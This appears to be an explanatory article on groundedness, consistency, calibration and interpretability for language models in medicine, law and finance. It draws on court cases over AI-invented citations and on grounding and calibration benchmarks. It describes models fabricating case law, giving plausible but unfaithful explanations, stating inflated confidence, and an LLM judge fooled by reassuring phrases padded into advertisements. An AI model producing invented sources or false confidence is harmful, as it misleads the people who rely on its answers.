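# Groundedness, consistency, calibration and interpretability as requirements for language models in high-stakes use

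## What the four properties mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Doctors, lawyers and bank staff use such programs for high-stakes work, in which a wrong output can cause someone to lose their health, liberty, money or life, or is hard to undo. They can rarely check every answer, because a full check would take as long as doing the work by hand. They can, however, ask for four properties that make an unchecked answer safer to act on. Groundedness concerns what the answer is based on, consistency concerns whether the model would give it again, calibration concerns how confident the model is in it, and interpretability concerns why the model gave it.

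### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer piece by piece. It takes the user's text (the prompt) and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts over. The pieces are strictly "tokens", which may be parts of words, but "word" will do here. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, which Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, write in the usual way, with x for the prompt and y₁ to y_T for the words of the answer:

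p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

The program usually picks the next word by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that after the words "The dose is" a model gives "5" a probability of 60%, "10" a probability of 30% and "20" a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 1, the program draws in those proportions. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, it always takes the most likely word. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce "5" on one run and "10" on the next.

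As *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out, these figures are probabilities of words and phrases, and they depend on the prompt. A 60% chance of writing "5" does not mean there is a 60% chance that 5 is the right dose, so researchers have to test whether the two match.

A developer first trains the model to predict text, which produces the base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Many products add retrieval, in which the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. These passages change the next-word probabilities but don't guarantee that the answer will follow them, and Tamo and colleagues note that models often give unsupported answers even when given the relevant passage.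 An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database.

### Groundedness

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks a model for the daily dose of a fictitious blood thinner for an elderly woman whose kidney function is slightly below normal. The pharmacist includes the drug's entry from the hospital's formulary, its list of approved medicines and doses. The entry lists 10 mg once daily for adults and 5 mg once daily for adults with reduced kidney function, but sets no threshold for "reduced". In this example, the right dose for her is 5 mg.

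Groundedness is the degree to which an identified source, here the formulary entry, supports each claim in the output. The answer "5 mg once daily, with the evening meal" is only partly grounded, because the entry gives the dose but does not mention meals. The answer may still be consistent, calibrated and interpretable. This would be the case if the model gives the same answer every time, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and its explanation correctly traces the dose to the kidney line and the advice about meals to its training.

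The advice about meals may also be true. Factuality, meaning whether a claim is true of the world, is separate from groundedness. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) counts even a well-supported claim as ungrounded if it disagrees with the documents supplied. A grounded claim that is false is more dangerous. If a misprint in the formulary reads 50 mg, a model that copies it gives a perfectly grounded answer that could kill the patient. The common word "hallucination" covers both plausible output that is false and plausible output that has no support in its source, so a pharmacist can't tell from the word which problem has occurred.

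### Consistency

A model is consistent if its answers keep the same meaning when someone repeats or rewords the question, and do not contradict one another. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found that researchers use many narrow definitions, some of which conflict. The most common is that f(X) = f(Y) whenever inputs X and Y have the same meaning, where f is the model's output. Others are based on rules of logic. For example, a model that affirms a statement should reject its negation.

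Suppose the pharmacist asks on Monday and gets an answer of 10 mg, citing the adult line. On Tuesday a colleague words the question differently and gets 5 mg, citing the kidney line. Both answers have support in the entry because it does not define "reduced". Each has a confidence of 50%, and half of the answers given at that confidence are right. Each also correctly reports which line the model followed. Someone who asks only once would not notice the inconsistency.

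Testers therefore either reword the prompt or run the same prompt many times. Novikova and colleagues warn that repeated runs at a high temperature can exaggerate the problem, since they force the model to produce words it normally would not. They also call consistency a prerequisite for high-stakes use. That is reasonable for a dose but less so for brainstorming, where they grant that variety helps. Even for a dose, consistency is only a minimum, because a model that always answered 10 mg would be consistent and would still harm this patient. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which proposes consistency across contexts as a measure of credibility, gives the same caution.

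### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, each with probability 0.7. If the model is well calibrated, around 700 of them are toxic.

A miscalibrated answer to the pharmacist could be "5 mg once daily, 99% sure". The kidney line supports it, the model repeats it on every run, and the stated reason is the real one. But across a hundred borderline patients, the answers given at 99% are right for only seventy. The pharmacist can't see this from one answer because calibration is a property of a set of answers. Only someone who has kept count can tell the pharmacist how often answers given at 99% are right.

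*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) warns that a model can answer questions well while its probabilities are wildly off. Liang and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy and calibration depends on the test, with higher accuracy accompanying worse calibration on HellaSwag and better calibration on OpenBookQA. A model can also give the same answer repeatedly with the wrong level of confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which evaluates how nine models put simulated probabilities into words, is named for this problem.

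Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to double-check. Another model might give 60% confidence to all its right answers and 55% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but a pharmacist who rechecked every answer below 58% would catch every error.

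Liang and colleagues separately measure whether a model can tell hard questions from easy ones. They score the model only on the share of questions where its confidence is highest and count the rest as abstentions, as if it had declined to answer. They note that many models can make this distinction even when their raw probabilities are wrong. The right cut-off depends on the use. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that a model built for entertainment may sound certain on weaker grounds than one built for a mission-critical task.

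### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what in the input or the model produced an output. One main approach is to read the reasons the model states, either after its answer or in a "chain of thought", the working it writes out beforehand. The other, called mechanistic interpretability, is to analyse the model's internals. Researchers look for the internal activity that determines an output, alter it, and see whether the output changes.

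Suppose the model tells the pharmacist "5 mg once daily, 90% sure, because her kidney function is reduced." The formulary supports the dose and the reason, the answer is the same on every run, and nine in ten such answers are right. But the word "elderly" in the prompt produced the answer. The model still gives 5 mg when the kidney result is deleted, and it gives 10 mg for a young man with failing kidneys. A pharmacist who believed the stated reason would expect it to give him 5 mg too.

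That explanation is plausible without being faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. A faithful explanation describes what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the distinction for language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there because it has legal consequences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which do not always agree.

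### Correctness is a separate matter

An answer can be correct and still fail on all four properties. In the earlier example of the misprinted formulary, the kidney line reads 50 mg, but the model correctly answers 5 mg. The answer is ungrounded because the source contradicts it. The model cites the kidney line as its reason, but that line cannot have produced the figure, so the explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model is also miscalibrated, because it gives 99% confidence when half of such answers are wrong, and inconsistent, because it answers 50 mg on the next run.

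Tamo and colleagues had models diagnose 1,000 intensive-care patients from their records, and used an automatic checker to score whether the record supported or contradicted the reasoning given for each diagnosis. They call a correct diagnosis with contradicted reasoning a "lucky guess". For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, working without retrieval, 26.0% of diagnoses were lucky guesses and 24.9% were correct with clear support. For Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, the figures were 9.3% and 43.8%. Some of the lucky guesses may be the checker's mistakes. Kenthapadi and colleagues report that checkers of this type perform poorly on statements about time, negation and quantity, which are common in medical records.

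In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether the reasons models give for their answers are the real causes. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as a real cause. Only 23.3% of the concepts met this criterion. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%), and it fell as the models' answers became more consistent (rank correlation −0.47).

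The conclusion that accuracy and consistency do not prove that a model's reasons are faithful is sound. But this test does not show that correct and consistent answers have worse reasons. An easy exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used them all would keep its answer when one was deleted. And an answer that varies between runs will sometimes change by chance after a deletion, which makes inconsistent models look better on this test. In the worked example, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" is counted as having changed the answer, although the case as printed does not name that syndrome.

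### Where the demand comes from

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022), a Stanford benchmark, tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and scored seven qualities, including accuracy. It was early in calling calibration and the expression of uncertainty "especially critical" for high-stakes settings, including those where models inform decisions such as screening job applicants. Its closest measure to consistency is robustness to small changes in the input that keep the meaning, such as typing errors. Such changes could sharply lower the scores of the models tested, which have long since been replaced. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories.

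The benchmark did not measure interpretability, because doing so requires more than a model's inputs and outputs. It also left out provenance, or where a claim comes from, though the team named this as a priority for later work. Two of the four properties were therefore missing for practical reasons, not because anyone had judged them unimportant. A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had linked the analysis of a model's internals to predictability and control.

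No published source appears to set out all four properties together. Kenthapadi and colleagues come closest, with a list that includes grounding, calibration, transparency, privacy, bias and copyright, but they do not name consistency. Law and safety engineering add other requirements, such as a lender's duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

Other papers propose different requirements. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) is about users who have no right answer to compare with, and grades a recommendation by how little it changes when the question is repeated or altered. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, asks for accuracy, calibration, robustness to paraphrase, and robustness to deliberate manipulation. The lack of the last of these among the four properties here is a real omission. Sarkar had a model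 judge whether advertisements for cryptoassets met a British rule on good outcomes for customers. Its accuracy was 74% on ordinary advertisements and 27% on ones padded with reassuring phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The size of the drop is uncertain, because the padded set had only 28 advertisements across two rules and Sarkar alone did the labelling. Still, a financial regulator would meet this weakness often, because advertisers have a motive to look for it, while a pharmacist would rarely meet it.

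## Groundedness: invented case law in court filings

A lawyer who asks an American court for a ruling must usually show that earlier rulings support it. Each citation names a case, the court that decided it, and the volume and page where anyone can read the opinion. Court filings are a good place to study groundedness because nearly every legal claim cites a source that the opposing side has a reason to look up. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious cases, and lawyers have continued to cite such cases since.

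### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal trial court, the Southern District of New York, to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, the company Affable Avenue. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, looked up the citations in Feldman's brief and found at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that when she told Feldman a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

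Feldman testified that he had not had time to go to a law library to use the main legal databases. He had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then used AI to review the brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and found that AI had invented the cases. Whichever account is correct, the brief still contained fourteen invented cases after the three reviews.

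His next two filings had the same problem. In a written apology to the court, he attributed a sentence to *Mata* that does not appear in the opinion. Failla traced it to a law firm's article about the case. In August he submitted a reply brief that gave two citations for "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C." One led to an appeal against a criminal conviction and the other to a ruling about pet stores. The case he needed was a different *Himmelstein*, which the other side had cited correctly on the pages his brief referred to.

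On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits. She relied partly on Rule 11. Under that rule, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the document's legal claims. At a minimum, the lawyer must read the cases. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints her reasons. She objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his filings despite repeated warnings, and to his evasive answers afterwards, but not to AI as such.

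On 9 October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, the National Law Review (2026) reports. They had asked for $43,086.59. She accepted that their work had saved the court time, but cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited means.

The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how ungrounded a filing was. A week before the fee award, Judge Margo Brodie in Brooklyn ruled that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing one invented case, which he had found with an AI tool and not checked. She imposed no sanction, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note on the ruling, *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026). Failla was punishing a pattern of conduct, and a court could reach a different result on the same bad citations if the lawyer admitted the errors at once.

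### Grades of failure

*Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided on 30 September 2026, involved citation errors that are harder to find than an invented case. Antonio Miller, a service member representing himself, had cited authorities that Judge Nina Wang thought bore the "hallmarks" of AI invention. According to her description, quoted in a separate National Law Review article, some citations had basic details wrong, such as the court. Others identified a real case but misdescribed what it decided, and one gave the opposite of the actual outcome. Wang struck Miller's objections from the record, refused to let him file a corrected version, and ordered him to explain by 21 October why she should not sanction him.

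These distinctions affect any count of "hallucinated citations". In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another New York case, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if its address led to a different case that had nothing to do with the point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He excluded wrong page numbers, wrong names, and real cases on the right topic whose holding the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although he called these last citations grossly misleading. His definition suited his purpose of deciding whether someone had made the cases up. As a measure of groundedness, it would miss misdescribed cases, which are the hardest failure to spot because a quick search finds a real case with the right name.

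Wang had met that failure before, in the defamation suit *Coomer v. Lindell*. She had already sanctioned two defence lawyers over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. After the trial, another defence brief claimed that "the 10th Circuit", a federal appeals court, had recognised in *Capital Solutions* that a jury's decision on punitive damages is entitled to finality. The case is real, but a lower court decided it, and it does not support the point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reprints the lawyer's explanation that he had checked the citations and had used no AI beyond the research service Westlaw. Wang was sceptical. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before language models existed, so one cannot tell from an error of this kind alone whether a model produced it.

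### Measuring support claim by claim

Researchers who score a model for groundedness do much the same work as a lawyer checking a brief.

1. They split the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. The sentence about *Capital Solutions* contains at least two, one about which court decided the case and one about what it decided.
2. They find the passage that each claim cites. An invented case fails at this step, and wrong details make the passage harder to find.
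3. They judge whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A misdescribed case fails here, and only someone who reads the opinion will notice.
4. They count the results.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes instructions for a language model to judge, sentence by sentence, whether a response is supported by its source. Suppose the source reads "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The sentence "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradicted, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the source does not mention prices. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The instructions tell the judge to use no outside knowledge unless it is trivial, so the claim about prices is unsupported even if it is true.

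Two figures summarise the result:

claim support = supported claims ÷ all claims

citation support = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Consider a hypothetical memo by a model on whether a tenant may withhold rent. It makes ten claims and has eight citations.

| Claims | What the memo cites | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A real case that supports the claim | Supported |
| 6 | A real case that supports the claim, with the wrong page number | Supported, once found |
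| 7 | A case that does not exist | Unsupported |
| 8 | A real case that decided the opposite | Contradicted |
| 9 and 10 | Nothing | Unsupported |

Claim support is 6 out of 10 (60%), and citation support is 6 out of 8 (75%). A stricter checker who rejects the citation with the wrong page number would get 50% and 62.5%, so a published score means little without the scoring rules.

Both figures are needed because a model can raise either one while lowering the other. A memo that cites a supporting source for its safest claim and makes nine other claims without citations has 100% citation support and 10% claim support. A memo that cites five cases for every sentence may support all its claims even though most of the citations don't support the sentences they are attached to, and a lawyer would have to read every case to find out.

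Neither figure takes account of how much each claim matters. The score would still be 60% if claim 7 in the memo had decided whether the tenant could stay in her home. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeal decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation to support a legal standard. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court only admonished him, partly because nobody disputed the standard. The government's lawyers had also missed the errors. A reader who already knows that a statement is right has little reason to look up its source.

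### Research tools that search for cases

A model that answers without retrieval has no source document to show, and a volume number it invents looks just like a real one. According to Kenthapadi and colleagues, getting models to cite sources for what they learned in training is an open problem. Retrieval avoids part of the problem, because the system can show the passage it found.

Among companies that sell legal research tools, Casetext advertised the method as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such claims in what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of these tools. They fixed their plan before they saw the results, so they could not choose a scoring rule to suit the outcome. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products,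 Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model they used for comparison.

If 17% of answers are hallucinated, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has an 84% chance of receiving at least one. At 33%, the chance is 98%. The study covers products from 2024, and the rates may well have changed. Its more lasting result is that retrieval reduced hallucinations without eliminating them, so a lawyer using such a tool still had to open the cases.

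### Scores on a grounding benchmark

For newer models, Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark measures how well a model keeps to a document. Each of its 1,719 tasks pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request that a person wrote, such as a question about what one appeals court concluded on medical marijuana prosecutions. The model has to answer from the document alone. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the rent memo above would score zero. Longer answers are more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims passes 82% of the time and one with thirty passes 55%.

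A model could keep its score high by giving vague answers. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but useless. The benchmark therefore also fails answers that do not address the request, which lowered scores by one to five percentage points in the first version.

Language models also judge the answers, because people could not read thousands of long answers for every new model. Jacovi and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 402 answers, using the best instructions found for each judge. GPT-4o passed 32% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded and failed 17% of the grounded ones. The corresponding figures were 45% and 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56% and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benchmark averages over several judges because models rated their own answers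 an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and checked them on 320 labelled answers. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 68 of these answers were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 and GPT-5 passed 22. GPT-4o, with the older instructions, had passed 48, so the new judges are better, but they still pass about a third to a half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 also failed 69 of the 252 grounded answers.

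The table gives the December 2025 scores of seven of the fifteen models tested, next to their scores on factual questions they had to answer from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document (%) | Correct from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
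| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

No model released in 2026 is among them. An early Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score on the first version of the benchmark, 83.6% in January 2025. The judges had changed by the end of the year, so the lower scores then do not mean that models got worse.

Because the judges make mistakes, a score of 74.2% also does not mean that a quarter of the answers contain something unsupported. If the two judges made mistakes at the same rates as on the labelled answers, a model that was always grounded would score about 78%, and one that was never grounded about 42%. The best models would then be close to the highest score the judges can give. But o3 scored below 42%, which suggests that the error rates differ from model to model. Differences of a few points between models should carry little weight in choosing one, and a hospital or law firm would learn more by having its own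 staff label a few hundred answers. The benchmark leaves out requests that need expert knowledge or complex reasoning, and working out what a judicial opinion decided often needs both.

### When the search does not find the answer

A search system usually returns the closest passages it has, whether or not any of them answers the question. Suppose a lawyer asks how much notice a landlord must give before ending a commercial lease, and the system finds three opinions about residential leases that each mention thirty days. These passages are relevant but do not settle the question, so the model should abstain. Yet each passage makes the model more likely to write "thirty days", and a citation to a real opinion makes the answer look checked. The same model might have abstained without the passages, so retrieval can undermine abstention even though it is meant to make answers safer.

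Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence of how models handle this choice. In another part of their benchmark, models use a web search tool to answer 1,884 questions, most of which need several steps. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 3.7% of them, got 64.6% right and, by subtraction, got 31.7% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22.2%, got 69.8% right and 8.0% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 4.4% but got only 11.8% wrong, because it found the right answer more often than any other model.

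These results show that even with a search tool, a lot depends on the individual model. A court or clinic would probably prefer Claude 4.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.1 here even if the two had been equally accurate, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer may go straight into a filing. The figures combine good and bad searches, so they do not show how many of the wrong answers followed a failed search. They also do not show what the models would have done without search.

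One remedy is to add a separate step between the search and the answer that checks only whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. This check can be too lenient or too strict. If it is too strict, the tool will refuse questions it could have answered by combining two passages, and lawyers will go back to a chatbot that always answers.

### When the document and the model's memory disagree

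What a model learned in training can also conflict with the document it is given. In law this happens whenever a court changes a rule after the training data ends. A lawyer who supplies the new ruling wants the model to follow it and ignore the hundreds of older texts that state the previous rule. FACTS Grounding (Jacovi et al.) likewise requires the model to leave out external knowledge even when it conflicts with the document.

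But the error can also be in the document, as with the misprinted formulary. A lawyer might upload a brief in which the other side describes a well-known ruling as the opposite of what the court decided.

The most useful answer would report what the brief claims and warn that the ruling appears to decide the opposite. A strict grounding test could fail this answer, because the document doesn't support the warning and, under the test's rule, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Training a model to do well on such a test may teach it not to mention errors it could have caught. It would be better to let the model use outside knowledge, provided it labels what comes from the document and what doesn't, and to score the two separately.

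The table above suggests that keeping to a document and knowing facts are different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with a document and poorly from memory, while o3 did the reverse, so a buyer cannot infer one score from the other. The scores don't prove that o3 was overriding its documents with things it remembered, because an answer can be ungrounded in other ways, such as by adding a conclusion that the text does not quite support.

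### Sources that are wrong or overruled

Even when a model's claims about an opinion are fully grounded, a lawyer still needs to check that the opinion is good law. Opinions stay in the printed volumes and databases after a higher court overrules them, so a model can find one, quote it exactly and describe it fairly, and every claim will pass a groundedness test. The text won't show that the opinion was overruled, because it was written before that happened. Lawyers check with a citator, a service that lists later cases citing an opinion and flags those that reject it. A retrieval tool can use the same information to filter its results, but only if someone keeps the records up to date.

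The source may also lack the authority that the answer gives it. The sentence Feldman attributed to *Mata* actually came from a law firm's article, and such articles do not bind a court. Even an accurate account of *Capital Solutions* would have carried less weight than a ruling by the appeals court that the brief named.

A source may itself be ungrounded. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* had copied his two nonexistent cases from another brief, which nobody could later locate. His citations would have been accurate to that brief. Feldman told Failla that he sometimes confirmed a case by finding other cases that cited it. She agreed that careful lawyers read how later courts have treated a ruling, but they also have to read the ruling itself.

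## Calibration: how sure a model is of its exam answers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two charts comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The first chart shows the base model, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy. Options that it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The second chart shows the model after post-training, when the match was much weaker. OpenAI found that the two versions nevertheless did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams it tried.

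### How to draw the chart

Suppose a tester gives a model a question with four options and reads off the probabilities for its next word: 70% for A, 20% for B, 7% for C and 3% for D. The right answer is B. OpenAI counted every option, so this question gives four entries, and only the one at 20% is a success. After many questions, the tester sorts the entries into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of successes in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

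A tester can also count only the option the model chose, which is closer to what a user would want to know. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its confidence averaged 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

These models are old, but post-training has since had the same effect on a newer one. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) draws the same charts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and finds that the base model is well calibrated but its post-trained versions are overconfident.

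Base models are not always calibrated. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* tested 17 models on questions that the supplied information could not settle, such as whether a survey respondent of a given age and sex earned more than $50,000. The base models overstated the uncertainty, and the post-trained ones understated it. High confidence is often justified on an exam question, which has one right answer that a good model may know, but predicting a stranger's income requires moderate probabilities.

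### Three measures

A chart is hard to compare across models, so researchers reduce it to a number. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p in each answer and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

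Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The third, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and gets six right, then ten answers at 0.6 and again gets six right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. Each right answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 0.06 + 3.24 + 0.96 + 1.44 = 5.70, and dividing by the 20 answers gives 0.285.

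The table compares this model with two others that also get 12 of 20 answers right.

| Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten answers (six right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on all twenty (twelve right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on ten (nine right), 0.3 on ten (three right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The model that always gives a confidence of 0.6 has a perfect ECE but no discrimination. The model in the last row has the same ECE but is far more useful, because a user who rechecks only the ten answers at 0.3 will find seven of the eight errors. The Brier score differs between the two models because it measures discrimination as well as calibration.

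ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 0.9 confidence and ten with 0.5, and gets seven right in each group. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.2. If both groups share one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers rarely justify their bins.

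They also regard AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. Which is more useful depends on the system. A hospital that only rechecks the model's least certain answers needs only a correct ranking, but one that acts on every answer above 95% confidence needs the confidences themselves to be accurate.

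### Where the confidence number comes from

The GPT-4 chart uses word probabilities, which most chatbot users never see. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and this works for almost any task, although the result varies with how they ask. A developer can instead build a separate predictor that estimates whether an answer is right. One type, called a probe, is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity. Another is a second language model trained on answers marked right or wrong.

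Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried all of these on the same answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model then got 63.0% of HotpotQA questions right and averaged 53.9% on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

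| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Word probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The stated percentages were useless. Their ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which suggests that the model claimed almost 100% nearly every time. The word probabilities were also far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so little doubt is left to measure by the time it writes the answer. The word probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table.

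Both separate predictors looked well calibrated on the questions they were trained on, but much less so on others. This matters for a hospital or bank that buys one, because staff will ask questions the developer did not foresee.

In the census study, *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, post-trained models were much better calibrated when asked for a number than when their multiple-choice probabilities were used, though their discrimination was slightly worse. A calibration result for one source of confidence therefore may not hold for another, even in the same model.

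### One answer or many tries

Because a model samples its words, it may answer an exam question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The probability that a particular answer is right can therefore differ from the probability that the model will get the question right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use "capability calibration" to mean a good match between a model's confidence and the second probability. They estimate that probability by running each question 100 times and counting the right answers.

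Suppose the model gets a question right on 60 of 100 runs. The ideal forecast of its capability is 0.6. But any single answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge of that answer would say 1 or 0. The two Brier scores differ by exactly the amount of chance in the results:

capability score = average single-answer score − variance of correctness

For a forecast of 0.6 on this question, that is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. The forecast is perfect, but checking it against one answer at a time gives an average score of 0.24.

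Capability is the right quantity to predict when deciding how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each try, its chance of at least one right answer in four independent tries is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. Someone who treated a single wrong answer as proof that the model could not solve the problem would predict zero. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by predicting whether Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model, would solve each of 500 mathematics problems within 64 tries. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe given only the question.

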